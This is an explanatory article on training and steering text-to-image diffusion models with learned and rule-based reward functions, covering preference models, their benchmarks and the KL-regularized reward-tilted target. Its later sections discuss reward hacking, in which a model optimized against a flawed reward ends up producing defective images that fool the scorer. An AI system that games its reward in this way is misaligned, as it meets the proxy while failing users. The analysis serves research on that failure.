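# Fine-tuning and steering text-to-image diffusion models with reward functions

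## How text-to-image diffusion models work and where a reward can act

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image matching a written prompt by removing the noise a little at a time. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images. The trained models can produce a wide range of images, but often not quite what the user asked for. One remedy is to use a reward function, which is any rule or model that gives an image and its prompt a numerical score. Engineers can use the score to train the network further, changing its weights (fine-tuning), or they can leave the weights alone and use the score to direct or select images during generation (inference-time steering).

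### Adding noise and learning to undo it

The standard formulation comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It starts with a procedure that destroys images. Take a training image x₀, shrink its values slightly, add a small amount of Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve), and repeat. After T rounds, 1,000 in their experiments, practically nothing of the picture remains. Nobody has to run the rounds one by one, because a sum of Gaussians is again a Gaussian, and the state after t rounds has a closed form:

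xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is a sample of random noise, and ᾱₜ sets how much of the original image remains at step t. As t grows, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

Each training iteration picks a random image and a step t, draws some noise ε, and mixes the two using this formula. The network receives the noisy result xₜ, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the caption c, and predicts the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖². No one grades the images during this process, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the noise.

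### The denoising step

Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise x_T, and each step draws a slightly cleaner state from a Gaussian:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = N(μ_θ(xₜ, c, t), σₜ² I)

Given the current state xₜ and the prompt, the next state follows a Gaussian distribution. Its mean μ_θ comes from the network, and the designer fixes its standard deviation σₜ beforehand. To get the mean, the sampler subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise from xₜ and rescales the result. It then adds fresh noise of size σₜ, except at the last step.

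Because each denoising step samples from a Gaussian, we can compute its log-probability exactly. It is −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ‖² / 2σₜ² plus a constant, so it measures how far the sample xₜ₋₁ landed from the mean μ_θ. We can't compute the probability of a finished image exactly, because it depends on every route from noise to that image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on the per-step probabilities instead.

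Rearranging the noising formula gives another quantity that many reward methods need, the predicted clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)) / √ᾱₜ

The estimate x̂₀ is the model's prediction of the finished image, computed from the partly denoised image xₜ. The sampler doesn't need to run the network again to get it, since it already has the predicted noise. An appendix to *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that the denoising step is equivalent to forming x̂₀ first and then sampling xₜ₋₁ given both xₜ and x̂₀.

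The estimate x̂₀ is an average, because a network that minimizes squared error learns the mean of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ. If the current state could still become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, x̂₀ is a blend of the two and may look like neither. The blur clears as the noise decreases. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first and details last. When they completed the same very noisy state several times, the results shared only their large features, while completions of a nearly clean state differed only in fine detail. The sampler therefore settles the composition early, when x̂₀ is least informative, which is a problem for methods that score an image partway through sampling and intervene.

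### Flow matching

Many newer generators use a simpler path between image and noise. Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced, mixes the two along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise)

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, v = ε − x₀, again by minimizing squared error. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with x − Δt · v_θ(x, c, t), where Δt is a small time step, until it reaches t = 0. It adds no noise along the way, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image.

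A straight path would need only one step, but the learned path bends because many training lines cross at any given point and the network learns the average of their velocities. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that researchers often use for reward experiments, takes 40 steps by default (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*).

Diffusion and flow models are closely related. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, treat the straight-line version as a special case of diffusion with a particular noise schedule. Diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler, DDIM, which is equivalent to the plain stepping rule above and is the zero-variance case in the notation of *Diffusion Models* (Maleki and Pourmoazemi, 2025). A flow model's output also gives a predicted clean image, x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v_θ. "Diffusion model" therefore covers both families here unless the difference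 matters, as it does for randomness. Reinforcement learning tries varied outputs and compares their scores, and some steering methods redraw the noise partway through, but a deterministic sampler adds no variation after the starting noise.

### Guidance, latents and the count of network runs

Simply feeding the caption to the network tends to give pictures that follow the prompt too weakly. The usual fix is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they discard the caption at random with some fixed probability, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time they combine the two predictions:

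ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, c) − w · ε_θ(xₜ)

With w = 0 this is the ordinary prediction. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

The name "classifier-free guidance" refers to an earlier technique, classifier guidance, which pushes each denoising step along the gradient of an image classifier's log-probability for the desired label. Ho and Salimans worried that good scores on classifier-based metrics might come from fooling the classifier, because following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which an image is altered until a classifier gives a confident answer. The same worry applies if a reward model replaces the classifier.

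Most text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most of the bits in a digital image describe details no viewer can perceive, and that the strongest pixel-level models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder network restores the image from that grid. With a reduction factor of 8 per side, a 1,024 × 1,024 image becomes a 128 × 128 grid. The model adds and removes noise only in this latent space, and a single pass through the decoder turns the final latent into a picture. In such models xₜ and x̂₀ are latents, so a reward function that takes pixels as input can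 score a half-finished image only after the decoder has run on the predicted clean latent.

Sampling compute is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is how many times the generator network runs. Ho, Jain and Abbeel's sampler needed 1,000 evaluations per image. Sampling in 40 steps takes 40 evaluations, or 80 with classifier-free guidance, which makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step. NFE doesn't count runs of the decoder or the reward model, which some steering methods use many times per image.

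### Why captioned images are not enough

The training loss began as a bound on likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to its training images. Improving likelihood doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the bits their best model encoded described imperceptible distortions, and they got better-looking samples by departing from the strict bound. Black and colleagues add that stricter likelihood training often makes images worse. They also point out that people rarely mention a picture's file size in its caption, so a prompt can't reliably request a particular size.

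A more ordinary failure is drawing the wrong number of objects. A request for twenty cream pitchers rarely produces twenty. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five open models, including FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image, with requests for everyday objects. People who had not seen the requests counted the objects in the images. For requests between 12 and 30, the models drew the exact number in 0 to 21% of images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's median count stayed between 4.5 and 8.5 regardless of the number requested. For requests between two and eight, asking for more objects usually did produce more.

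Commercial systems also get object counts wrong. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) scored five of them from 0 to 1 by how close the count came to the request. None reached 0.75 on prompts asking for 1 to 25 of one kind of object, and none exceeded 0.16 for 76 to 100. The results for the lower range are more reliable because human counters agree poorly on images in the higher range. The OpenAI images date from early 2025. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), a benchmark with 27 failure modes, human judges found that all five models tested failed completely in the category for counts of multiple objects.

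The cause of miscounting is not settled. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yue and Vance could recover the correct order of large numbers from the text signal that reaches the denoiser, and they found that the number word acts during the first denoising steps. But when they kept the starting noise and changed "twelve" to "twenty-five", the layout stayed the same while the count moved up or down with no consistent direction. Fine-tuning on pictures of counted crowds did not give the change a clear direction. Wadhwa and colleagues propose crowding as one mechanism. If n objects land at random among M distinguishable regions of the canvas, some share a region and merge, and the expected number lost grows roughly as n²/2M. With 100 regions, about two objects out of twenty would vanish, and about seven out of forty. They do not claim that crowding is the only cause, and it cannot explain pictures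 with too many objects. Whatever the mechanism, the training loss contains no term for a wrong count, but a reward function can supply one.

### Two places for a reward

For preferences that are harder to state as a rule, the established method, borrowed from language models, is to collect human judgments of the model's outputs, fit a reward to those judgments, and optimize the reward. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied a simple version of this method to images in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They wrote about 2,700 simple prompts that specified counts, colors or backgrounds, such as two green dogs on a table, and generated about 27,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.5. Labelers marked each image good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt. The researchers trained a small network to predict those marks from the image and the prompt. They then trained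 the generator further on its own images, weighting each by its predicted reward, and mixed in ordinary training images to keep the results natural.

That last step, fine-tuning, changed the weights θ in the denoising formula, which shifts the mean μ_θ at every denoising step for every image the model generates afterwards. Fine-tuning is done once, in advance, and the model then generates images as before, without using the reward function.

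A reward can also act during sampling, one image at a time, while θ stays fixed. It can be used to shift the mean of a denoising step towards a higher score, choose which of several partly denoised images to continue, or pick the best of several finished images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) explains that this kind of control is possible because an image forms over many steps, so a term added to the velocity can redirect it before it is finished, though having many steps also makes sampling slow. Steering needs no training run, but it requires computing the reward again for every new image.

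Fine-tuning and steering can use the same reward and aim for the same target, which is the base model's distribution of images reweighted towards high reward. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with their reward function. They also had the unmodified model generate several images for a prompt and kept the ones the function scored highest.

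## Where the reward comes from

Lee and colleagues asked their labelers whether a single image was good or bad. Most later reward models learn from comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two images for the same prompt. The model learns to score each image so that the scores predict those choices.

### From human choices to a score

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a typical case and one of the earliest. It started with 10,000 prompts from real users of an image generator, each with four to nine images, all from the public collection DiffusionDB. Professional annotators rated every image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine images can yield 36 comparisons. Two months of work produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts. The researchers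 also instructed the annotators on how to weigh these qualities when they conflicted, so the reward model partly learned the researchers' priorities.

The usual way to turn comparisons into a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let r(x, c) be the network's score for image x and prompt c. Let x_w be the image that the annotator chose and x_l the one the annotator rejected. The probability of that choice is then

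P(x_w ≻ x_l | c) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimizes −log P, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose the network scores image A at 1.2 and image B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 69%. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The size of the correction is proportional to the predicted probability of the outcome that didn't happen, so it is also larger when the annotator chose B (0.69) than when they chose A (0.31). If many people compare these two images and 69% choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is 0.8.

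The loss depends only on the difference between the two images' scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, and because every comparison is between images for the same prompt, training doesn't determine whether an image of a castle that scores 1.2 is better than an image of a cat that scores 0.9. The difference also reflects how many people prefer an image, not how strongly. If everyone prefers image A, even very slightly, training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

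### Scorers built on CLIP and BLIP

Most teams build their reward model from a network pretrained on images and text, usually CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Even without further training, the similarity between an image's vector and its prompt's vector, called CLIPScore, is a crude measure of whether the image matches the prompt.

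The simplest scorer built on CLIP is the LAION aesthetic predictor. Black and colleagues, who used it as a reward, describe it as a linear model on CLIP's features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 10. Its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector. The highest-rated images in its training data were mostly artwork. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, so it doesn't penalize an attractive image of the wrong subject.

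ImageReward does use the prompt. It starts from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and combines the image and text features, which a small network then turns into a score. Xu and colleagues trained it only on the ranked pairs described above, and had to freeze some of BLIP's layers because the model overfitted quickly.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons through a free web app from people who wanted the images. Users typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The training set held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, with images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers then fine-tuned a CLIP model, which they called PickScore, so that the inner product of its text and image embeddings predicted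 the users' choices, with a tie counting as a 50:50 preference. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. When PickScore and plain CLIP disagreed, PickScore often favored the prettier image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

The Human Preference Score, or HPS, has gone through three versions. The first two, both from 2023, are fine-tuned CLIP models. The first learned from about 25,000 choices by users. HPSv2 had about 798,000 comparisons from hired annotators, but its newest images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs to mark the upper end of the scale, and the picks of Midjourney users. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons. Apart from the Midjourney picks, each pair was judged by 9 to 19 people who had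 first passed a test against the choices of professional artists.

Ma and colleagues also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as input). Using the seven-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs from 63.5% to 76.9%. They also changed the loss. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread for each score, and training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the spreads of both images' scores, so that it can account for some of the annotators' inconsistency. The new loss added 0.6 points of accuracy on the same test and 2.2 on PickScore's.

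Scorers built on CLIP are poor at distinguishing captions that differ only in word order, and more preference data may not fix this. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, note that CLIP's text encoder tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, so it represents "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" almost identically. They tested scorers on Winoground, a set of paired images and captions in which the two captions use the same words in a different order. PickScore picked the right caption for both images of a pair 23.8% of the time and HPSv2 11.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing and 89.5% for people.

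### Scorers built on vision-language models

Lin and colleagues proposed VQAScore, a reward that needs no preference data. It asks a vision-language model "Does this figure show [prompt]?" and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. This measures whether the image contains what the prompt describes, not whether it is beautiful, so an ugly image that fits the prompt can score well. They trained a model for this purpose on 665,000 public examples of questions and answers about images. On Winoground, VQAScore reached two to five times the scores of CLIPScore and PickScore.

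Black and colleagues tried a less direct version of the same idea. They had LLaVA, a vision-language model, describe the image and then computed how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. Anything in the image that LLaVA doesn't describe can't affect the score.

UnifiedReward is a single model, trained on human preference pairs, that judges generated images, generated video, and answers to questions about images. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) class it as a generative reward model because it gives its verdict as text. HPSv3 instead adds a small separate network to the language model to output a number. Wu, Gao and colleagues argue that this extra network makes poor use of what the language model has already learned.

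RewardDance introduces a reward model of the same name, which receives two images, the prompt and a list of criteria, such as whether the right objects are there and whether any text is accurate. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the second image is better than the first. Its training data included written reasons for each verdict, which came from a larger model. Because RewardDance scores an image only relative to a reference, the team generated several images per prompt and used the model to select the best ones as references. They also compared three types of reward by fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Human raters scored the alignment of the images with their prompts at 70.8 for a conventional score, 71.6 for the probability of "yes" on single images and 73.0 for comparison with a reference. On ByteDance's Seedream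 3.0 the figures were 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6, so the format of the reward made only a small difference there.

A large general-purpose model can also serve as the judge without further training, and giving it written criteria helps. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) had a vision-language model explain why people preferred one image in a few labeled pairs, discarded explanations that did not reproduce the human choice, and merged the rest into a checklist. With this checklist in their instructions, three models agreed with people 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points more often on pairs of generated images. *RationalRewards* (2026) instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give reasons for its judgments, and it came close to GPT-5 at predicting preferences. A version that copied a larger model's outputs, without tying the reasons to known preferences, did 6.8 points worse on text-to-image pairs.

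### Rules in place of learned scores

A program can check some of a prompt's requirements. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) runs an object detector on the image to check whether the requested objects are present, in the right number and in the right positions. A second network checks their colors. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories, from a single object to two objects with different colors (*RAISE*, 2026). The same check works as a reward function. The detector learned from labeled objects in images rather than human preferences, so the score doesn't measure style, lighting or charm. It also can't verify a mood or an object outside the detector's categories, and if the detector misses one of four overlapping cups, it will penalize a correct image.

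To score lettering in an image, the program can read it with character recognition software and compute the edit distance to the requested text. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If the prompt asks for a sign with the word BAKERY and the software reads BAKRY, the distance is 1. Dividing by the six letters requested and subtracting the result from 1 gives a reward of 0.83. The rule needs no training, but the recognition software does, and it may misread ornate lettering that people can read. The reward also depends only on the lettering, so it doesn't measure the rest of the picture.

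Black and colleagues used an even simpler rule, the size of the image file after JPEG compression. This can be measured exactly and takes little compute, but most users don't care about it.

Since each kind of reward leaves something out, developers often add several together. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry model trained on about 5 million votes, several times the size of HPDv3. People cast the votes on the public Arena leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026, judging images from more than 100 generators. The model's score doesn't explicitly check the image against the prompt, so the paper combines it with a score for whether the requested content is present, penalties for unwanted additions and for known forms of reward hacking, and PickScore.

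### What makes a reward function strong

Whether a reward function is "strong" depends on what someone wants to do with it. At least six properties matter, and a reward can have some without the others:

- It agrees with people about images it has not met in training.
- It stays accurate on images unlike its training data, such as those from a newer generator.
- Its score changes when the image has a small defect, such as one object too many.
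- It gives useful scores to half-denoised images.
- Its gradient, the direction in which to change the image to raise the score, leads to better images.
- It runs fast.

Researchers have systematically measured little besides agreement with people, and those figures need careful reading because people often disagree with each other. In 2023, two of ImageReward's annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. ImageReward's accuracy on held-out pairs was 65.1%, about as good as another annotator. PickScore did better than people that year, at 70.5% against 68.0%, on a measure that gives half a point when either side declares a tie and on which random guessing earns 56.8%. But the people in that comparison were friends and colleagues of the researchers, guessing what a stranger had wanted from a prompt. Agreement also depends on how a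 team collects its data. Ma and colleagues reported average agreement of 59.9% for HPSv2's dataset and 76.5% for their own.

The main current benchmark comes from Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, or MMRB2. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images from newer generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports the accuracy of the same models on MMRB2 and on HPDv3's test set:

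| Model | HPDv3 (%) | MMRB2, text-to-image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.0 | 59.8 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.2 | 57.6 |

UnifiedReward-Thinking is a version of UnifiedReward that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last three rows show general-purpose models without preference training for this task. Hu and colleagues also report scores on MMRB2 of 54.7% for HPSv2 and 58.3% for VQAScore, where random guessing would score 50%.

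People agreed with one another on 95.3% of MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, but these were not ordinary pairs of images. Hu and colleagues first removed pairs on which nine AI judges were almost unanimous. They then discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, which left about half of those they had collected. Because the remaining pairs are clear to people and contested among AI judges, the benchmark exaggerates the gap between people and AI judges. It still shows that reward models get many choices wrong that people find easy.

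In 57.4% of the pairs, both images come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 70.4% on these pairs, compared with 79.7% on pairs from different generators. The lower figure is more relevant here because fine-tuning and steering both use the reward to compare images from a single model, which tend to resemble each other more than images from different models do.

Even so, a judge's accuracy on MMRB2 predicts how useful it is for selecting images. Hu and colleagues had seven general-purpose models each choose the best of eight images per prompt. Models with higher MMRB2 accuracy tended to produce larger gains on a separate benchmark, with a correlation above 0.8. When GPT-5 chose the images, a FLUX model's score rose from 73% to 79%.

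### Images unlike the training data

HPSv3 loses almost 17 points from the first column of the table to the second, more than any other model. Hu and colleagues suggest that several reward models were trained on an earlier generation of images and are less accurate on newer ones. Harder pairs also explain part of the drop, because Qwen3-VL-8B loses nearly 10 points even though it had no preference training that could become outdated. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lose less than 2 points. HPSv3 also has an advantage in the first column because its training pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs.

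A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data may matter more than its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues trained the reward model RewardDance in five sizes, from 1 to 26 billion parameters, and used each to fine-tune Seedream 3.0. Moving from 2 to 4 billion parameters lowered accuracy on images like the training data from 69.4% to 65.4%, but it raised accuracy on pairs from other datasets from 69.6% to 71.9%, and the fine-tuned generator improved by 4.2 points. They conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar data better predicts how much the generator will improve. The results at 8 billion parameters fit this conclusion less well, because accuracy on other datasets stayed the same while accuracy on familiar data rose by almost 10 points and the generator improved again. With only five models, which also differ in size, the experiment can't establish which kind of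 accuracy matters more.

Reward models also disagree with one another. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) trained predictors to pick generations that HPSv2 would score highly. On 100 prompts, ImageReward scored the ordinary image higher than the selected one more than half the time. A higher score from one reward model is therefore weak evidence that people would like the images better.

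### Small errors in the picture

A wrong count or a swapped color may barely change how an image looks overall, but it means the image doesn't match the prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models catch such errors by giving them one image and two prompts, one correct and one slightly wrong. Because the image is the same for both prompts, the models can't choose by how attractive it is. When the prompts described where objects are, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 picked the correct one 50 to 52% of the time, no better than chance, while HPSv3 reached 85.9%. On one of two counting tests, the three older models scored between 53 and 56%, and HPSv3 scored 62.7%.

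Su and colleagues then ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model without preference training, by asking it whether each image was a good image of the prompt. It beat HPSv3 on seven of the eight visual tests. HPSv3 was slightly ahead on the eighth, a counting test, and was much better at predicting human preferences (66.8% against 56.6%).

 

Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens a model's ability to recognize what is in a picture. They compare HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they treat as its starting model, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two versions. Su and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's pairs, so their conclusion doesn't rest on the HPSv3 comparison alone.

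Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, flaws and correctness, so a reward model can predict most preferences from looks alone. One remedy is to add training pairs that share an image but differ in the prompt. A reward model trained this way improved GenEval results by an average of 4.0% when used to select among finished images and 5.5% when used to guide fine-tuning. It also outperformed HPSv3 while training on a sixth as many preference pairs.

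A single score also doesn't show which quality changed it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise such a score by changing brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. The Arena reward model was trained on images with these properties randomly varied and noise added, to make its score less sensitive to such changes. Resolution is another limit. Ma and colleagues shrank HPSv3's training images to 448 × 448 pixels, about a fifth of the pixels in a 1,024 × 1,024 image, so very fine defects may disappear before scoring. Tests with visible artifacts are covered later, with the effects of a flawed reward on fine-tuning.

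### Half-denoised images, gradients and speed

Annotators judge finished images, but many steering methods need scores during denoising. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to score the predicted clean image at each of 40 denoising steps, for several generations from one prompt. Every score was low up to step 15. Some of the better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores reliably separated good results from bad ones only after step 30. The composition is fixed long before then, so a reward model can be accurate on finished images and still be nearly useless during the steps that decide the layout.

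ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 are neural networks, so a program can compute how the score responds to a change in any pixel. Xu and colleagues used such gradients to train a generator directly. An object count or an edit distance has no useful gradient because it jumps from one whole number to the next, and a commercial model behind a web interface typically returns only its answer. Reinforcement learning and selection among finished images need only the score, so they can still use these rewards. Even when a gradient is available, following it may change pixels in ways that raise the score without improving the picture. Ho and Salimans had the same worry about classifiers.

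A reward model's speed matters most when a method runs the model many times per image. For steering, Wu and colleagues replaced their comparison model with a lighter version that scores one image at a time without a reference.

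## The distribution that both approaches aim at

A generator that maximizes only expected reward does best by always producing the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. Most of the theory therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the base model. The size of the penalty determines which distribution of images the generator should produce, and this target is the same for fine-tuning and steering.

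### From a penalty to a target

Fix a prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x. For a new distribution q, the usual objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p), with KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log(q(x) / p(x))]

The first term is the average reward of images drawn from q. The KL divergence is zero when q and p are identical, and it grows as q concentrates on images that p rarely produces. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty for moving q away from p.

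The best q has a closed form, which *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives with one substitution. Define

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r(x)/β)]

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β log Z. When we put this into J(q), the terms with p(x) cancel, leaving

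J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is at q = p*. With λ = 1/β, the optimum is

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ r(x))

This is the reward-tilted distribution, and λ is the reward strength. At λ = 0 it equals the base model's distribution, and as λ grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring images.

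For two images a and b, the formula gives p*(a)/p*(b) = p(a)/p(b) · exp(λ(r(a) − r(b))). The rewards affect this ratio only through their difference, so the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt has no effect. If a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.4, tilting at λ = 1 multiplies the ratio by exp(0.8) ≈ 2.2. Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so values of λ for different rewards are not comparable. An image that the base model never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

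### A reward with one error

Suppose that 90% of the base model's images for some prompt are ordinary and get a reward of 0, and 9% are good and get 1. The remaining 1% have a defect that fools the reward function, so they get 2. At λ = 1, the three weights are 0.90 × 1, 0.09 × 2.72 and 0.01 × 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 1.22, gives the new shares:

| λ | Ordinary (%) | Good (%) | Defective (%) | Average reward |
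|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 74 | 20 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 43 | 32 | 26 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 94 | 1.94 |

As λ increases, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of good images peaks at 32%, near λ = 2.25, and then falls. The best setting for users may be a much lower λ. If a good image is worth +1 to them, an ordinary one 0 and a defective one −1, the average value is 0.08 for the base model and peaks at 0.14 near λ = 1.2. At λ = 2 it is down to 0.06, which is worse than with no tilting, although the average reward is more than seven times the base model's.

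These bad results come from the target itself, not from poor optimization. Besides the base model, only r shapes the target, so a better optimizer more closely matches whatever r scores highly, including images it scores highly by mistake. At λ = 5, a method that failed to reach the target could easily produce better pictures than one that reached it.

The base model gives some protection because defective images start out rare, but the λ needed to overcome it grows only logarithmically with their rarity. A defective image becomes as likely as an ordinary one when λ times the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. Here the logarithm is ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5 and the rewards differ by 2, so λ = 2.25 is enough. If the defect were a thousand times rarer, λ = 5.7 would be enough.

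*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same rise and fall in language models and calls the turning point the hacking threshold. It also describes cases in which true quality keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls before it improves, depending on how true quality varies with the proxy reward. If the highest-scoring images were also the best, a larger λ would keep improving true quality.

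### Methods that drop the penalty

Several methods optimize only the reward. Black and colleagues state their objective as expected reward, with no KL term. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, put the fine-tuning method published with ImageReward in the same group, and contrast it with DPOK and adjoint matching, which fine-tune with a KL penalty. Steering methods can also drop the penalty. Singhal and colleagues describe SVDD, which repeatedly continues only the highest-scoring of several candidates, as targeting the limit of infinite λ. In the example above, 100% of the images would be defective in that limit.

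Without a penalty, often the only thing keeping the model near its starting point is the decision to stop training. In *Adjoint Matching*, Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning a flow-matching model on ImageReward with and without the penalty. They measured quality with a different reward model, HPSv2, and diversity as the average distance between images for the same prompt. The base model scored 17.9 for quality and 56.5 for diversity. With the penalty, quality was 23.3 and diversity 43.1 at λ = 1,000, and 24.5 and 37.2 at λ = 12,500. DRaFT-1, which has no penalty, reached a similar quality of 24.4, but its diversity was only 27.4. Its results also depended heavily on when training stopped.

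### The soft value of a half-denoised image

p* is a distribution over finished images. One way to sample from it is to generate many images with the base model and pick one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)). Singhal and colleagues point out that this is inefficient when high-reward images are rare, because most of the computation goes into low-reward images. Steering toward high-reward images during denoising requires an estimate of how promising a half-denoised state is.

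The right measure is the soft value, which Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*, write as

Vₜ(xₜ) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ]

The expectation covers all the images that the base model could still produce from xₜ. For a finished image there is only one, so V₀ = r. Earlier values follow from later ones through a recursion:

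exp(λ Vₜ(xₜ)) = E[exp(λ Vₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) | xₜ]

The ideal denoising step takes the base model's step and reweights it by the soft value of the state it leads to:

p*(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · exp(λ Vₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) / exp(λ Vₜ(xₜ))

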